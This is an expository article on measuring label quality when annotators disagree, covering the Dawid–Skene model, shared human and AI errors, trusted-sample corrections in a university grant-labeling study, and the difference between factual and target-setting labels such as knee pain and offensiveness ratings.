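Adding raters doesn't help when most of them accept the same wrong answer, and many tasks have no biopsy or answer key to show who was right. But the pattern of disagreement gives some evidence about who is more accurate. If two radiologists usually agree and a third often differs from both, the third is probably making more mistakes. Statistical methods built on this idea estimate the true labels and each annotator's accuracy at the same time. In good conditions, they can show without an answer key that an AI is more accurate than the people who check it. But when some annotators share mistakes, they can rank the people and the AI in the wrong order.

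Torrance (1994) warns that the simpler method of treating the most senior annotator as correct and counting how often the others differ generally overstates junior doctors' error rates, unless the senior doctor is always right. If a senior and a junior doctor are each right on 90% of yes/no cases and err independently, they differ on 18% of cases, so the junior doctor's error rate appears to be 18% instead of 10%.

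### The Dawid–Skene model

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) treated every annotator as fallible. They studied patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true answer. They used a latent-class model, which assumes that each item has a true class that nobody observes, such as "sick" or "healthy".

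Each annotator has an error table with one row per true class. The row gives the probability that the annotator assigns each possible label to items of that class. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the table shows which mistakes the annotator tends to make. For example, a cautious doctor's table might show that she calls 98% of sick patients sick, but also 20% of healthy ones.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the model out in full. Let π(*k*) be the share of items in class *k*, let θⱼ(*k*, *l*) be the probability that annotator *j* gives label *l* to an item of class *k*, and let yᵢⱼ be the label that annotator *j* gave to item *i*. If errors are independent, the probability of seeing all the labels in the dataset is

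∏ᵢ Σₖ π(*k*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, yᵢⱼ).

For each item and candidate class, the formula multiplies the class's share of items by each annotator's probability of giving the label they gave if that class were the true one. It adds up these products over all the classes, then multiplies the sums across items. The result is the likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the class shares and error tables that maximize it.

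The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm estimates the true classes and the error tables together. It starts with a guess at the classes, usually the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the error tables by counting. It then uses those tables to work out the probable classes with Bayes' rule, and repeats the two steps.

In the first step, it holds the tables fixed and calculates the probability that each item belongs to each class:

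pᵢ(*k*) = π(*k*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ π(*m*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*m*, yᵢⱼ).

In the second step, it holds those probabilities fixed and recounts the tables, with each item counting partly toward each class:

θⱼ(*k*, *l*) = (sum of pᵢ(*k*) over items that *j* labeled *l*) / (sum of pᵢ(*k*) over all items that *j* labeled).

The new π(*k*) is the average of pᵢ(*k*) over all items. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

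In the university lecture *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise*, Zhao (2026) works through an example in which three annotators judge whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. One annotator, an expert, labels it positive. The other two, one who overuses "negative" and one who answers at random, label it negative.

| If the truth is | Share of class | Expert gives "positive" | Biased annotator gives "negative" | Random annotator gives "negative" | Product | Probability |
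|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.0683 | 93% |
| Negative | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.0032 | 4% |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 2% |

The majority vote is "negative", but the model assigns a 93% probability to "positive" because the expert chose that label. The expert labels positive sentences "positive" 23 times as often as negative ones, while the other two annotators' labels are weak evidence.

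The second step updates the expert's table. Suppose the expert labeled three of five sentences positive. If the current probabilities of being truly positive are 0.80, 0.93 and 0.90 for those three sentences and 0.05 and 0.10 for the other two, the expert's estimated rate of recognizing positive sentences is 2.63/2.78, or 0.95.

In Zhao's simulation of 80 sentences and four annotators, one of whom labeled at random, the majority vote was right about 71% of the time and the Dawid–Skene model 79%. When a fairly good annotator replaced the random one, the model labeled only one more sentence correctly than the majority vote did. The method is most useful when annotators differ a lot in skill.

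Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". With little data, it can also estimate error rates of exactly zero, which would mean that an annotator never makes a particular mistake. To avoid this, Pullin and colleagues give each row of each table a weak prior belief, roughly equivalent to eight imaginary ratings that are 60% correct.

Some extensions of the model estimate each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's skill, since annotators who are usually reliable may all do badly on a blurred image. Another extension, *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026), estimates annotators' skill while training a language model, and treats each label as a mixture of the language model's own prediction and a random guess. If there are *K* possible labels and an annotator has skill β, the probability of a label is β times the language model's predicted probability for it, plus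 (1 − β)/*K*. This works even when each item has only one label, because the language model can compare similar items, whereas majority voting and Dawid–Skene need several labels per item.

On three datasets with real crowdworkers, *REALM* scored 2.9 points higher on average than the best rival method. But the researchers kept only the best and worst annotators from each dataset, which favored *REALM* by making differences in skill unusually easy to find.

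### Two people, one AI and no answer key

A small example shows how disagreement alone can reveal annotators' accuracy. Suppose half the true answers in a yes/no task are "yes" and each annotator is equally accurate on "yes" items and "no" items. For an annotator with accuracy *a*, let *s* = 2*a* − 1, so that *s* is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. For a pair of annotators, let *c* be the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

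If errors are independent, two annotators agree with probability *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) and disagree with probability *a*₁(1 − *a*₂) + *a*₂(1 − *a*₁). Subtracting gives

*c* = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1) = *s*₁*s*₂.

Suppose two people are each 80% accurate and an AI is 95% accurate. Then *s* is 0.6 for each person and 0.9 for the AI. The people agree with each other on 68% of items, so *c* = 0.36, and each agrees with the AI on 77%, so *c* = 0.54. A researcher who sees only these rates of agreement can recover the AI's accuracy. Multiplying the two human–AI values and dividing by the human–human value cancels out the people's accuracy:

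*s*(AI) = √(0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36) = 0.9,

which corresponds to 95%. The equivalent formula for either person gives 0.6, or 80%.

In real projects, people sometimes agree more with AI than with each other. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of web text, two groups of three people labeled 575 documents each, and two AI models labeled them too. Each of the six people had a higher average kappa with the AI models than with the other people. If all the errors were independent, this would suggest the models were the better annotators. But a model that had learned the habits the people share could produce the same result, as in the made-up chest X-ray example.

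### When annotators share mistakes

Now suppose that the two people are still 80% accurate but often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they had the same training. Both are wrong on 10% of items, when independent errors would put this at 4%. They now agree on 80% of items, so *c* rises from 0.36 to 0.60. Nothing has changed between them and the AI, so those values stay at 0.54. But the formula now gives

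*s*(AI) = √(0.54 × 0.54 / 0.60) = 0.70,

or an accuracy of 85%. For each person it gives √0.60 = 0.77, or 89%. The AI is 15 points more accurate than either person, but the estimate puts it 4 points behind. The formula assumes that people agree only because they are right or by chance, so it takes their shared mistakes as a sign of skill.

The same error can inflate the estimated accuracy of AI annotators. Suppose a specialist is 90% accurate and two AIs are each 85% accurate, but the AIs agree on 90% of items because they learned from similar data. Their *c* is 0.80, whereas it would be 0.49 if their errors were independent. The formula gives an estimated accuracy of 95% for the AIs and 81% for the specialist. If the two AIs were copies of one model and always gave the same answer, the estimates would be 100% for the AIs and 78% for the specialist, which is the rate at which the specialist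 agrees with them.

| Annotators | Agreement within the pair | Pair: true and estimated accuracy | Third annotator: true and estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people and an AI, independent errors | 68% | 80%, 80% | 95%, 95% |
| Two people who share mistakes, and an AI | 80% | 80%, 89% | 95%, 85% |
| Two AIs that share mistakes, and a specialist | 90% | 85%, 95% | 90%, 81% |

AI models are likely to share mistakes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) point out in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that developers train models on overlapping text and synthetic data, and that some models learn from the outputs of others. So adding a model from a second company may help less than adding a person who thinks differently.

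### What the data can and cannot settle

Statisticians call a quantity identified if an unlimited amount of data would reveal its value. In a review of latent-class methods in medicine, Walter and Irwig note that researchers can estimate error rates without a trusted standard only "under certain conditions". The Dawid–Skene model requires three such conditions.

With only two annotators, a *c* of 0.36 could mean that both are 80% accurate, or that one is perfect and the other is 68% accurate. A yes/no task in which annotators may err more often in one direction requires at least three. The model then has seven unknowns (the share of "yes" items and two error rates per annotator), and the three annotators' answers form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies sum to one and so give seven independent values.

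The researcher also has to assume that the annotators are right more often than wrong overall. If the accuracies in the example were reversed, so that the people were right 20% of the time and the AI 5%, all the rates of agreement would be the same, and the researcher couldn't tell the two cases apart from the data.

The third condition is that errors are independent. A fourth annotator makes it possible to test this condition, but not always to fix the problem when it fails. Suppose a second AI, also 95% accurate, joins the two people and the first AI. If errors are independent, *c* for the two people times *c* for the two AIs should equal the square of *c* between a person and an AI, as in 0.36 × 0.81 = 0.54². When the people share mistakes, the product rises to 0.60 × 0.81 = 0.49 while the square stays at 0.29, which shows that the conditions don't all hold.

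But the mismatch doesn't show which pair shares mistakes. We would see these rates of agreement if the people were 80% accurate and shared mistakes, while the AIs were 95% accurate and made independent ones. We would also see them if the people were 89% accurate and made independent mistakes, while the AIs were 85% accurate and shared theirs. The AIs are better in the first case and the people in the second, and we couldn't tell which case is true by having the same four annotators label more items.

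If the same items mislead all four annotators, even the test for independence can miss the problem. Their errors may look independent because each annotator departs from the shared wrong answer at random. The model's estimate of the truth is then that shared wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that, without any assumption about how AI models make or share mistakes, the models' answers alone can't narrow down the share of items that are truly "yes". That share could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models and items there are. Their one-line proof is that the answers might follow the same pattern on true and false items, in which case they can't be used to tell them apart. Assuming that true items tend to get at least as many "yes" answers doesn't help, because the two patterns could still be identical.

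### Certifying that a model beats its annotators

Xu and colleagues, who ran the shape-counting experiment, tried to avoid assuming independence. They calculate an upper limit on the average human annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's, rather than estimating anyone's exact accuracy. If the model's lower limit is above the human upper limit, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

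The ceiling extends the rule that agreement is at least the square of accuracy. With *K* annotators, the average annotator's accuracy is at most

√((1/*K*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(*i* and *j* agree)).

This assumes that when one annotator is right, the others are at least as likely as usual to be right. Shared mistakes are consistent with this assumption and only raise the ceiling. The sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the ceiling too high when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a lower, approximate ceiling that leaves out these self-comparisons.

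The floor on the model's true accuracy is the rate at which it matches the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote. This assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to give that same wrong answer. The model then repeats the annotators' mistakes no more often than it is right where they are wrong, so its match rate can't exceed its true accuracy.

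They applied the test to published results on two collections of labeled text. In one, people rated sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Approximate ceiling for people | Strict ceiling for people | Best model's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
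| Film reviews, five classes | 0.660 | 0.790 | 0.591 |
| Relation between two sentences | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.919 |

The best models passed on the two-class reviews and the sentence pairs. The confidence that the model beat the average annotator was over 99.9% for the sentence pairs but only 62% for the two-class reviews. Both figures allow for the limited number of test items and use the approximate ceiling. No model passed on the five-class reviews, but a floor below the ceiling doesn't show that the models were worse than people.

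The assumption behind the floor is the weak point, because a model trained on people's labels may learn their mistakes. In the made-up chest X-ray example, the readers match each other on 82% of images, so the ceiling is √0.82, or about 91%. The model that copies the readers' shared rule and adds some mistakes of its own matches the ideal panel on 92% of images. It passes the test, although it diagnoses slightly fewer patients correctly than the readers do.

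Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions in their experiment with colored shapes, and both held. But the models in that experiment, unlike the language models, had learned from computer-generated pictures instead of people's labels, so they had no human mistakes to imitate. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a few labels known to be correct, which seems necessary for any model trained on the annotators it is supposed to outperform.

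### Whether an AI may take an annotator's place

Many researchers want to know whether they can hire fewer people and use an AI for the rest of the labeling. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it compares how well the AI's label and the missing person's label match the remaining people's labels. It then calculates how often each does at least as well as the other. Because the AI is cheaper, the researcher subtracts a small allowance from the person's figure. The AI wins against that person if its figure is still higher by more than chance would explain. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for making several comparisons.

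On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with at least one wording of the instructions. The models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

The test judges the AI by how well it matches the other annotators' labels, so passing doesn't show that the AI is more accurate than any of them. If three of the readers in the chest X-ray example took part, a model that was always right would score about four percentage points below each of them, because it would disagree with their shared wrong answer on the misleading images. It could pass only because of the allowance for cost. The test suits a project that wants more labels like the ones it already has, including on tasks with no single right answer, but a developer who wants to know whether the AI has become more accurate than its annotators needs another method.

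### Four machine readers and $100 billion in grants

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, November 2026) shows these problems in a real project, an attempt to estimate how much money private American donors give universities for research. Donors describe each grant on their tax returns in a few words, such as "General support" or "Cancer research", and someone has to decide whether the purpose is research. The records contained 121,070 different descriptions, and the main analysis covered grants worth $102 billion.

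Four machine readers labeled every description as research, not research or unclear. They were a program with fixed rules and three language models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Their totals for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. One description can matter a great deal, since the single word "Education" covers $13.9 billion in grants in the full records. (All four machines labeled it "not research".)

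Koomullil fitted the Dawid–Skene model to the four sets of machine labels, without any human labels, and estimated the total at $14.0 billion. A version that allowed some descriptions to be harder than others fitted the labels slightly better but gave a total of $15.0 billion. The labels alone can't show which total is closer to the truth, because a model can predict the machines' answers well and still be wrong about the grants. Koomullil writes that an unsupervised model "recovers at best the readers' consensus".

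Three people had also labeled a sample of 651 descriptions. They disagreed about whether 152 of these were research, so they discussed those and settled on a label for each. All three language models differed from the final human labels on 3.8% of the sample. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 0.2%. Some of the excess may come from difficult descriptions on which each model erred separately, but agreement among the three models is still much weaker evidence than it seems.

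Some of the models' apparent mistakes were probably human errors. An earlier version of the study used only the first person's labels as the reference, and all three models differed from that person on 59 descriptions. On 47 of those, at least one of the other two people had given the models' answer. After the discussion, all three models differed from the reference on 25 descriptions instead of 59.

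### What a small trusted sample adds

A modest number of trustworthy labels can show whether the AI or the people are more accurate when the pattern of agreement cannot. In the example with two people who share mistakes, the formula estimated the AI's accuracy at 85% and the people's at 89%. If a laboratory test revealed the truth for 100 randomly chosen items, we would expect the AI to be right on about 95 and each person on about 80. That gap is more than three times its standard error, so 100 items would very probably show that the AI is better.

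A trusted sample can also correct a total. In simplified form, the calculation is

corrected total = machine's total + Σ (weight × amount × (human label − machine label)),

where the sum covers the sampled items, labels are 1 for research and 0 otherwise, and the weight is the number of items each sampled one represents. If a machine calls too many grants research, the sample reveals roughly how much money is involved, and the formula subtracts it. The method doesn't require the machine's errors to be independent or rare. Koomullil used a more elaborate version of it on the grants.

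| Source of labels | Own total ($ billion) | Corrected total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Fixed rules | 13.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| Dawid–Skene model | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 13.6 |

The machines' totals differed by as much as $2.5 billion before correction and $0.4 billion after. But the human sample alone gave almost the same answer, $13.45 billion, and adding the best combination of machine labels reduced the margin of error by only a few percent. Koomullil had already used the language models' votes to choose which descriptions people should read, so the sample already drew on most of the information the machines could add. In a simulation where people read a simple random sample, the machine labels made the estimate far more precise.

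Chen and colleagues show how to bound the share of items whose correct answer is "yes" when a researcher knows only an AI's minimum accuracy. Say earlier checks establish that the AI answers "yes" on at least a share *a* of items whose correct answer is "yes", and "no" on at least a share *b* of the rest. If it answers "yes" on a share *w* of new items, the share whose correct answer is "yes" lies between (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* and *w*/*a*. With *w* = 0.3 and both *a* and *b* at 0.9, the range is 22% to 33%. That is still wide, but without the checks it would be 0% to 100%.

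Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that even a 95% accurate AI can badly distort a study if its errors are related to what the study measures. Suppose public and private universities receive equal numbers of grants, and 20% of each group's grants are for research. If the AI mislabels 10% of all the private universities' grants as research and labels everything else correctly, it is 95% accurate overall but creates a false ten-point difference between the groups. A trusted sample needs enough items from each group to reveal such errors.

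Trusted labels can also teach a program when to believe each annotator. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 20,000 pairs, each with a passage from company accounts and an accounting rule, and asked whether the passage met the rule. People then labeled 8,837 pairs on which the models had disagreed. A program trained on these labels, with access to both the pairs and the models' answers, scored 81.7% on a weighted average of F1 scores, compared with about 71% for the best single model and about 67% for majority voting. It also beat eleven methods that used no human labels, including Dawid–Skene.

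The comparison has two weaknesses. The program was tested on labels from the same analysts who had taught it, so it may have scored higher by learning their habits. Nobody checked the 11,161 pairs on which the three AI models agreed. As with the audits of answer keys, checking only disagreements leaves shared mistakes uncorrected.

Some methods try to do without trusted labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates one AI's error rates from its repeated answers to the same questions, without assuming that those answers are independent. The method needs no trusted labels if the AI separates true items from false ones clearly enough, but it depends more on its statistical assumptions being right. It is therefore reasonable to use alongside a trusted sample, but risky to use in place of one.

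The labels in the sample still have to be reliable. Koomullil repeated the analysis of the grants with each person's labels as the reference, and the total came to $11.3 billion, $10.1 billion and $14.0 billion. With the labels the three people had agreed on after discussion, it was $13.5 billion. The range between individuals is 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error from sampling, so reading more descriptions would do little to narrow it. The discussion was also limited to the descriptions on which people had disagreed, as it is in panels of doctors. Some of the disagreement may come from facts that one person overlooked, and some from different views of what should count as research.

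## Labels that report a fact and labels that set the target

A knee X-ray can be labeled with both a radiologist's grade of the joint damage and the patient's report of how much the knee hurts. If a model disagrees with the radiologist about the damage, the radiologist may be wrong, but a model that disagrees with the patient about the pain is almost certainly wrong, even if it has done well on other knees.

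### One knee, two labels

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, the breakdown of the joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. The grade predicts pain poorly. Black and low-income patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or the grade misses damage that is more common in their knees.

To find out which, researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley and the University of Chicago trained a neural network to predict patients' ratings of their knee pain from their X-rays, as Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) recounts. The 4,172 American patients had rated the pain in each knee during everyday movements on a scale of 0 to 100. The team trained the network on data from 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295.

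| | Radiologists' grade | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all variation in pain explained | 10% | 16% |
| Share of the racial gap in pain explained | 9% | 43% |
| Share of the income gap explained | 16% | 32% |
| Share of the education gap explained | 8% | 30% |

Black patients' ratings were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same model score. The model kept its advantage when the team sorted its scores into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, so the advantage didn't come from finer measurement.

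The radiologists may have applied the scale correctly and still missed what the network picked up. According to Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, the scale dates from the 1950s and came from a "not very diverse population". A developer who had used the grades as the reference standard would have counted the network's discoveries as errors.

Nobody knows what those discoveries are, since the team could not tell which features of the knee the network used. It may have relied partly on shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the label for reasons unrelated to the knee. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily this happens by training models on the same collection of X-rays to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health reports that the models were surprisingly accurate. The pain model passed several checks that make a shortcut less likely but can't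 rule out every one. For example, it still predicted pain among patients of the same race and income, and it did not seem to depend on one hospital's images.

Leskovec's summary, "the pain is in the knee", also overstates the results. More than half of the racial gap and 84% of the variation in pain remained unexplained. *Factors associated with predicting knee pain using knee X-ray and personal factors* (Kim, 2024) used a survey of 5,191 Koreans and found that depression and living in a rural area were among the factors that predicted pain in people whose X-rays looked normal. A pain report is therefore a very good label for pain but a noisy one for joint damage.

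### Three questions to ask about a label

A label of fact estimates something that is true or false whatever the labeler thinks. A target-setting label wholly or partly determines which answer is right. For example, if a developer wants a chatbot to write in the style a customer likes, the developer is trying to satisfy the customer's choice between two drafts, and there is no further fact behind that choice for an expert to look up.

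The two kinds of label differ in whether the labeler would withdraw them on learning more. A radiologist who has overlooked a bony growth will change the grade when a colleague points it out. A patient who learns that her X-ray looks normal may be puzzled, but she won't conclude that her knee doesn't hurt.

Labels differ in whether anything outside the labeler can show that they are wrong. A scan or an operation can show that a radiologist was wrong about the state of a joint. For pain there is only indirect evidence, such as a limp, and doctors believe that evidence because it usually matches what patients say.

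Replacing the labeler affects these two kinds of label differently. A hospital that replaces a radiologist with a better one gets better answers to the same question, but replacing the patient changes the question, because the new patient's answer is about a different knee.

Target-setting labels can also contain mistakes. The patient might tick the wrong box or misremember last week. We would normally correct her mistakes by asking her again, but we could correct the radiologist's without consulting the radiologist.

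One label can also serve both purposes. The knee researchers used pain reports as evidence of a fact, the damage to the knee, and found them informative but noisy. For a surgeon who wants to know whether an operation has helped, the same reports set the target.

### Whether offensiveness is a fact

Companies use labels of offensive speech to train the systems that moderate online posts. Suppose one annotator calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another doesn't. More information about the remark might not change either annotator's mind, and no measurement would settle the dispute. Replacing one of them with someone older or from another country might well change the label without making it more accurate. By all three tests, the label at least partly sets the target.

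One question about a post can have a factual answer even when another depends on the reader. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) treats offensiveness as mainly a matter of readers' perspective, but uses an author's other posts to correct labels of that author's stance. If a labeler mistakes a sarcastic post for sincere support of a politician, the author's other posts can reveal the error.

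Developers can also turn the annotator's task into a question of fact by writing a definition. *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech on Twitter, recruited 36 annotators and told them to strictly follow detailed guidelines instead of their own views. A tweet counted as hateful if it promoted violence against people, or attacked, abused or threatened them, because of a characteristic such as race or gender. An annotator who thinks this definition is too narrow can still apply it correctly, and a model might apply it more accurately than any of the annotators. The people who wrote the definition set the target, and the model's accuracy in applying it is no evidence that they chose a good definition.

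### Disagreement as information

Without such a definition, researchers have usually taken a majority vote. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier papers for the objection to this practice. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators can reflect real differences in interpretation rather than failed annotation. Davani and colleagues argued in 2022 that a majority vote on subjective tasks can erase important differences between people.

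Suppose 10% of a website's users belong to a group that a certain word insults. All of them find it offensive, and nobody else does. If three randomly chosen users vote on a post containing the word, the majority will call the post offensive only 2.8% of the time. With 11 voters, that falls to about 0.03%. A larger panel measures the majority's opinion more reliably, but the developer may have wanted to know whether the post insults the people it is about.

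Tie-breaking rules can add to the problem. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a competition dataset of offensive posts in Hindi, English and German. When two annotators disagreed about a post, the organizers could use the label from the more "reliable" one, judged by how often that person's earlier labels had matched other people's. An annotator who consistently held a minority view would look unreliable, so their labels would lose in tie-breaks as well as in majority votes. Latent-class models, which assume one truth per item, can give that annotator's labels less weight for the same reason.

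The reply is that not all disagreement deserves this respect, because annotators get tired, click the wrong button and misunderstand what they read. In *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021), a study of tweets about the 2020 American election, annotators overlooked offensive abbreviations such as "POS" ("piece of shit") until a discussion of their disagreements brought them up. A developer who kept those labels as a minority perspective would be preserving the mistakes of annotators who had missed the insult, not a different view of what is offensive.

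### Asking the same person twice

Chew and colleagues use four invented examples to show how these causes of disagreement differ. In each, two people label a remark on two occasions and later review their own labels.

| Remark | First person | Second person | Cause of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | Offensive both times, stands by it | Not offensive both times, stands by it | Different standards |
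| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | Not offensive both times, stands by it | Offensive, then not; disowns the first label | A slip |
| "Whatever you say, boss." | Offensive both times, stands by it | Not offensive both times, disowns both labels | Second person keeps missing the sarcasm |
| "Oh, that's just perfect." | Changes label, stands by neither | Changes label, stands by neither | Too little context |

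Repeating an item gives an estimate of how much disagreement is careless. Suppose two people judge whether posts are offensive. Each changes their own label on 18% of posts when they see them again, and they disagree with each other on 34%. If the changes are random slips, each person slips 10% of the time, because two readings then differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Two people with identical views would also differ on 18% of posts. If *d* is the share of posts on which their views really differ, then

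0.34 = 0.18(1 − *d*) + 0.82*d*,

which gives *d* = 0.25. They hold different views on a quarter of the posts, and slips account for the rest of the disagreement.

The calculation goes wrong if people remember their first answers, because they will then look more consistent than they are, and too much of the disagreement will seem to come from differences in their views. Waiting longer between rounds reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds. Repetition also can't detect people who miss the sarcasm every time. To find them, someone has to point out the sarcasm and ask whether they would keep the label, as in the retraction test.

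Few projects seem to do any of this. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking whether annotators give the same label when they see an item again, and its authors knew of no earlier hate-speech project that had done so.

Chew and colleagues found a suitable dataset on another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators had labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. Two months later they judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The fitted model implies that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. Annotators departed from the consensus far more often on ambiguous pairs than on others, but their odds of later rejecting their own label were about a third lower on the ambiguous pairs.

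This suggests that many of the minority labels reflected careful readings, even on a task that sounds like a matter of logic. But the study had only four annotators, and it identified ambiguous pairs partly from how people had labeled them, so its method produced some of the link between ambiguity and departures from consensus. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may keep agreeing because they share a bad shortcut rather than a perspective.

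An annotator can change labels systematically without correcting a mistake. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones but started one step apart, so random slips can't explain the change. Language models were more consistent and started the functions at the same places from run to run. The study had only one human reader, so it can't establish how common such shifts are, but it suggests that consistent labels don't always reflect more thought.

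### Ratings that mix facts with taste

The preference ratings used in RLHF usually combine both kinds of label. Suppose a rater prefers a warm answer with a wrong date to a curt answer with the right one. If she changes her choice after learning the date is wrong, her original label contained a factual mistake. If she keeps it because she only wanted encouragement, the label reflected her taste. The developer sees the same click in both cases, and a reward model trained on it learns to favor wrong dates along with warmth.

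Asking separate questions about accuracy and tone helps, but someone still has to decide how much each matters. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied this weighting in reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers as a group turned the three scores into a rating, assuming only that a higher score never lowers the rating. Contribution mattered most by far. Using a simplified model of the decision process, they estimated that nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if every reviewer had used this shared weighting.

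Kitch and Shah call a reviewer's departure from the shared weighting a bias. That is reasonable from an author's point of view, since a paper's acceptance shouldn't depend on whether it reached the reviewer who cares most about presentation. But that reviewer may have made no mistake about the paper, and another may have noticed a serious problem that none of the three scores covers. The shared weighting describes what reviewers usually do, and it becomes the right weighting only if the conference adopts it. Kitch and Shah suggest using it to flag unusual reviews so that someone can look at them before changing anything, which seems better than correcting them automatically.

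Lin and colleagues studied nine experts who rated business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. When experts rated some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one point. These percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how unstable expert ratings are in general.

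The same study tried to make a small language model imitate each expert. On average, it matched the expert's exact score 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues see a gradient from qualities a reader can judge from the text to ones that depend on outside knowledge and values. They may be right, but random guessing on a five- or ten-point scale would match more than 4% of the time. The model must have been using the scale differently from the experts, so its failure is weak evidence of how subjective innovativeness is. Telling the model an expert's stated criteria, in addition to their background, made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote down these criteria after scoring, and may not have known exactly how they had made their decisions.

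### Executives judged by their own checklists

Experts did much better than models on *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a test of business decisions. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on in Europe, and gave each task a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts graded every answer without knowing who or what had written it. An answer counted as solving a task if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric that included reasoning and communication.

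The best of six models, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks. For 33 of them, the experts also wrote answers.

| On the 33 shared tasks | Experts | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 92.4% | 39.4% |
| Checklist items met | 94.9% | 54.8% |
| General rubric (out of 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| Ranked first among all answers | 74% | 9% |

The experts lead by a wide margin on the checklist and a modest one on the general rubric. The people who wrote these answers had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had also rewritten each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model met no more than 60% of the items. That process favors requirements that a model would miss, whether or not another executive would miss them too.

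In one example, the model has to write a one-page memo advising a German grocery chain on whether to expand into Italy. Part of what makes an answer good is factual, such as whether the plan would push the company's debt above its limit. The checklist also requires the memo to break down capital spending by year, compare labor costs with those of staying out of Italy, and weigh the political risk of job cuts. These requirements are sensible, but another executive might prefer a shorter memo that leaves some of them out. The two graders of one model's answer nearly agreed on the checklist, giving it 2 and 1.5 out of 8, but they rated the practicality of its advice 5 and 2 out of 5.

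The blind rankings are better evidence that the experts' answers were superior, because graders could rank an answer first for any reason. But the graders also had to fill in the checklist, which may have influenced their preferences. *EuroExec* shows that models often fail to do what a particular expert wants when the expert hasn't stated it. Testing whether models have worse business judgment would require answers from executives who had not seen the checklists, and preferably checklists from several executives for the same task.

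### Predicting a person's label

A model can outperform people on target-setting labels in the sense that it predicts one person's labels better than another person does. Arnal and colleagues had an AI judge rank the answers too. Its rankings correlated with individual experts' rankings at 0.47 to 0.51, depending on the method of ranking, while two experts' rankings correlated with each other at 0.34 to 0.43.

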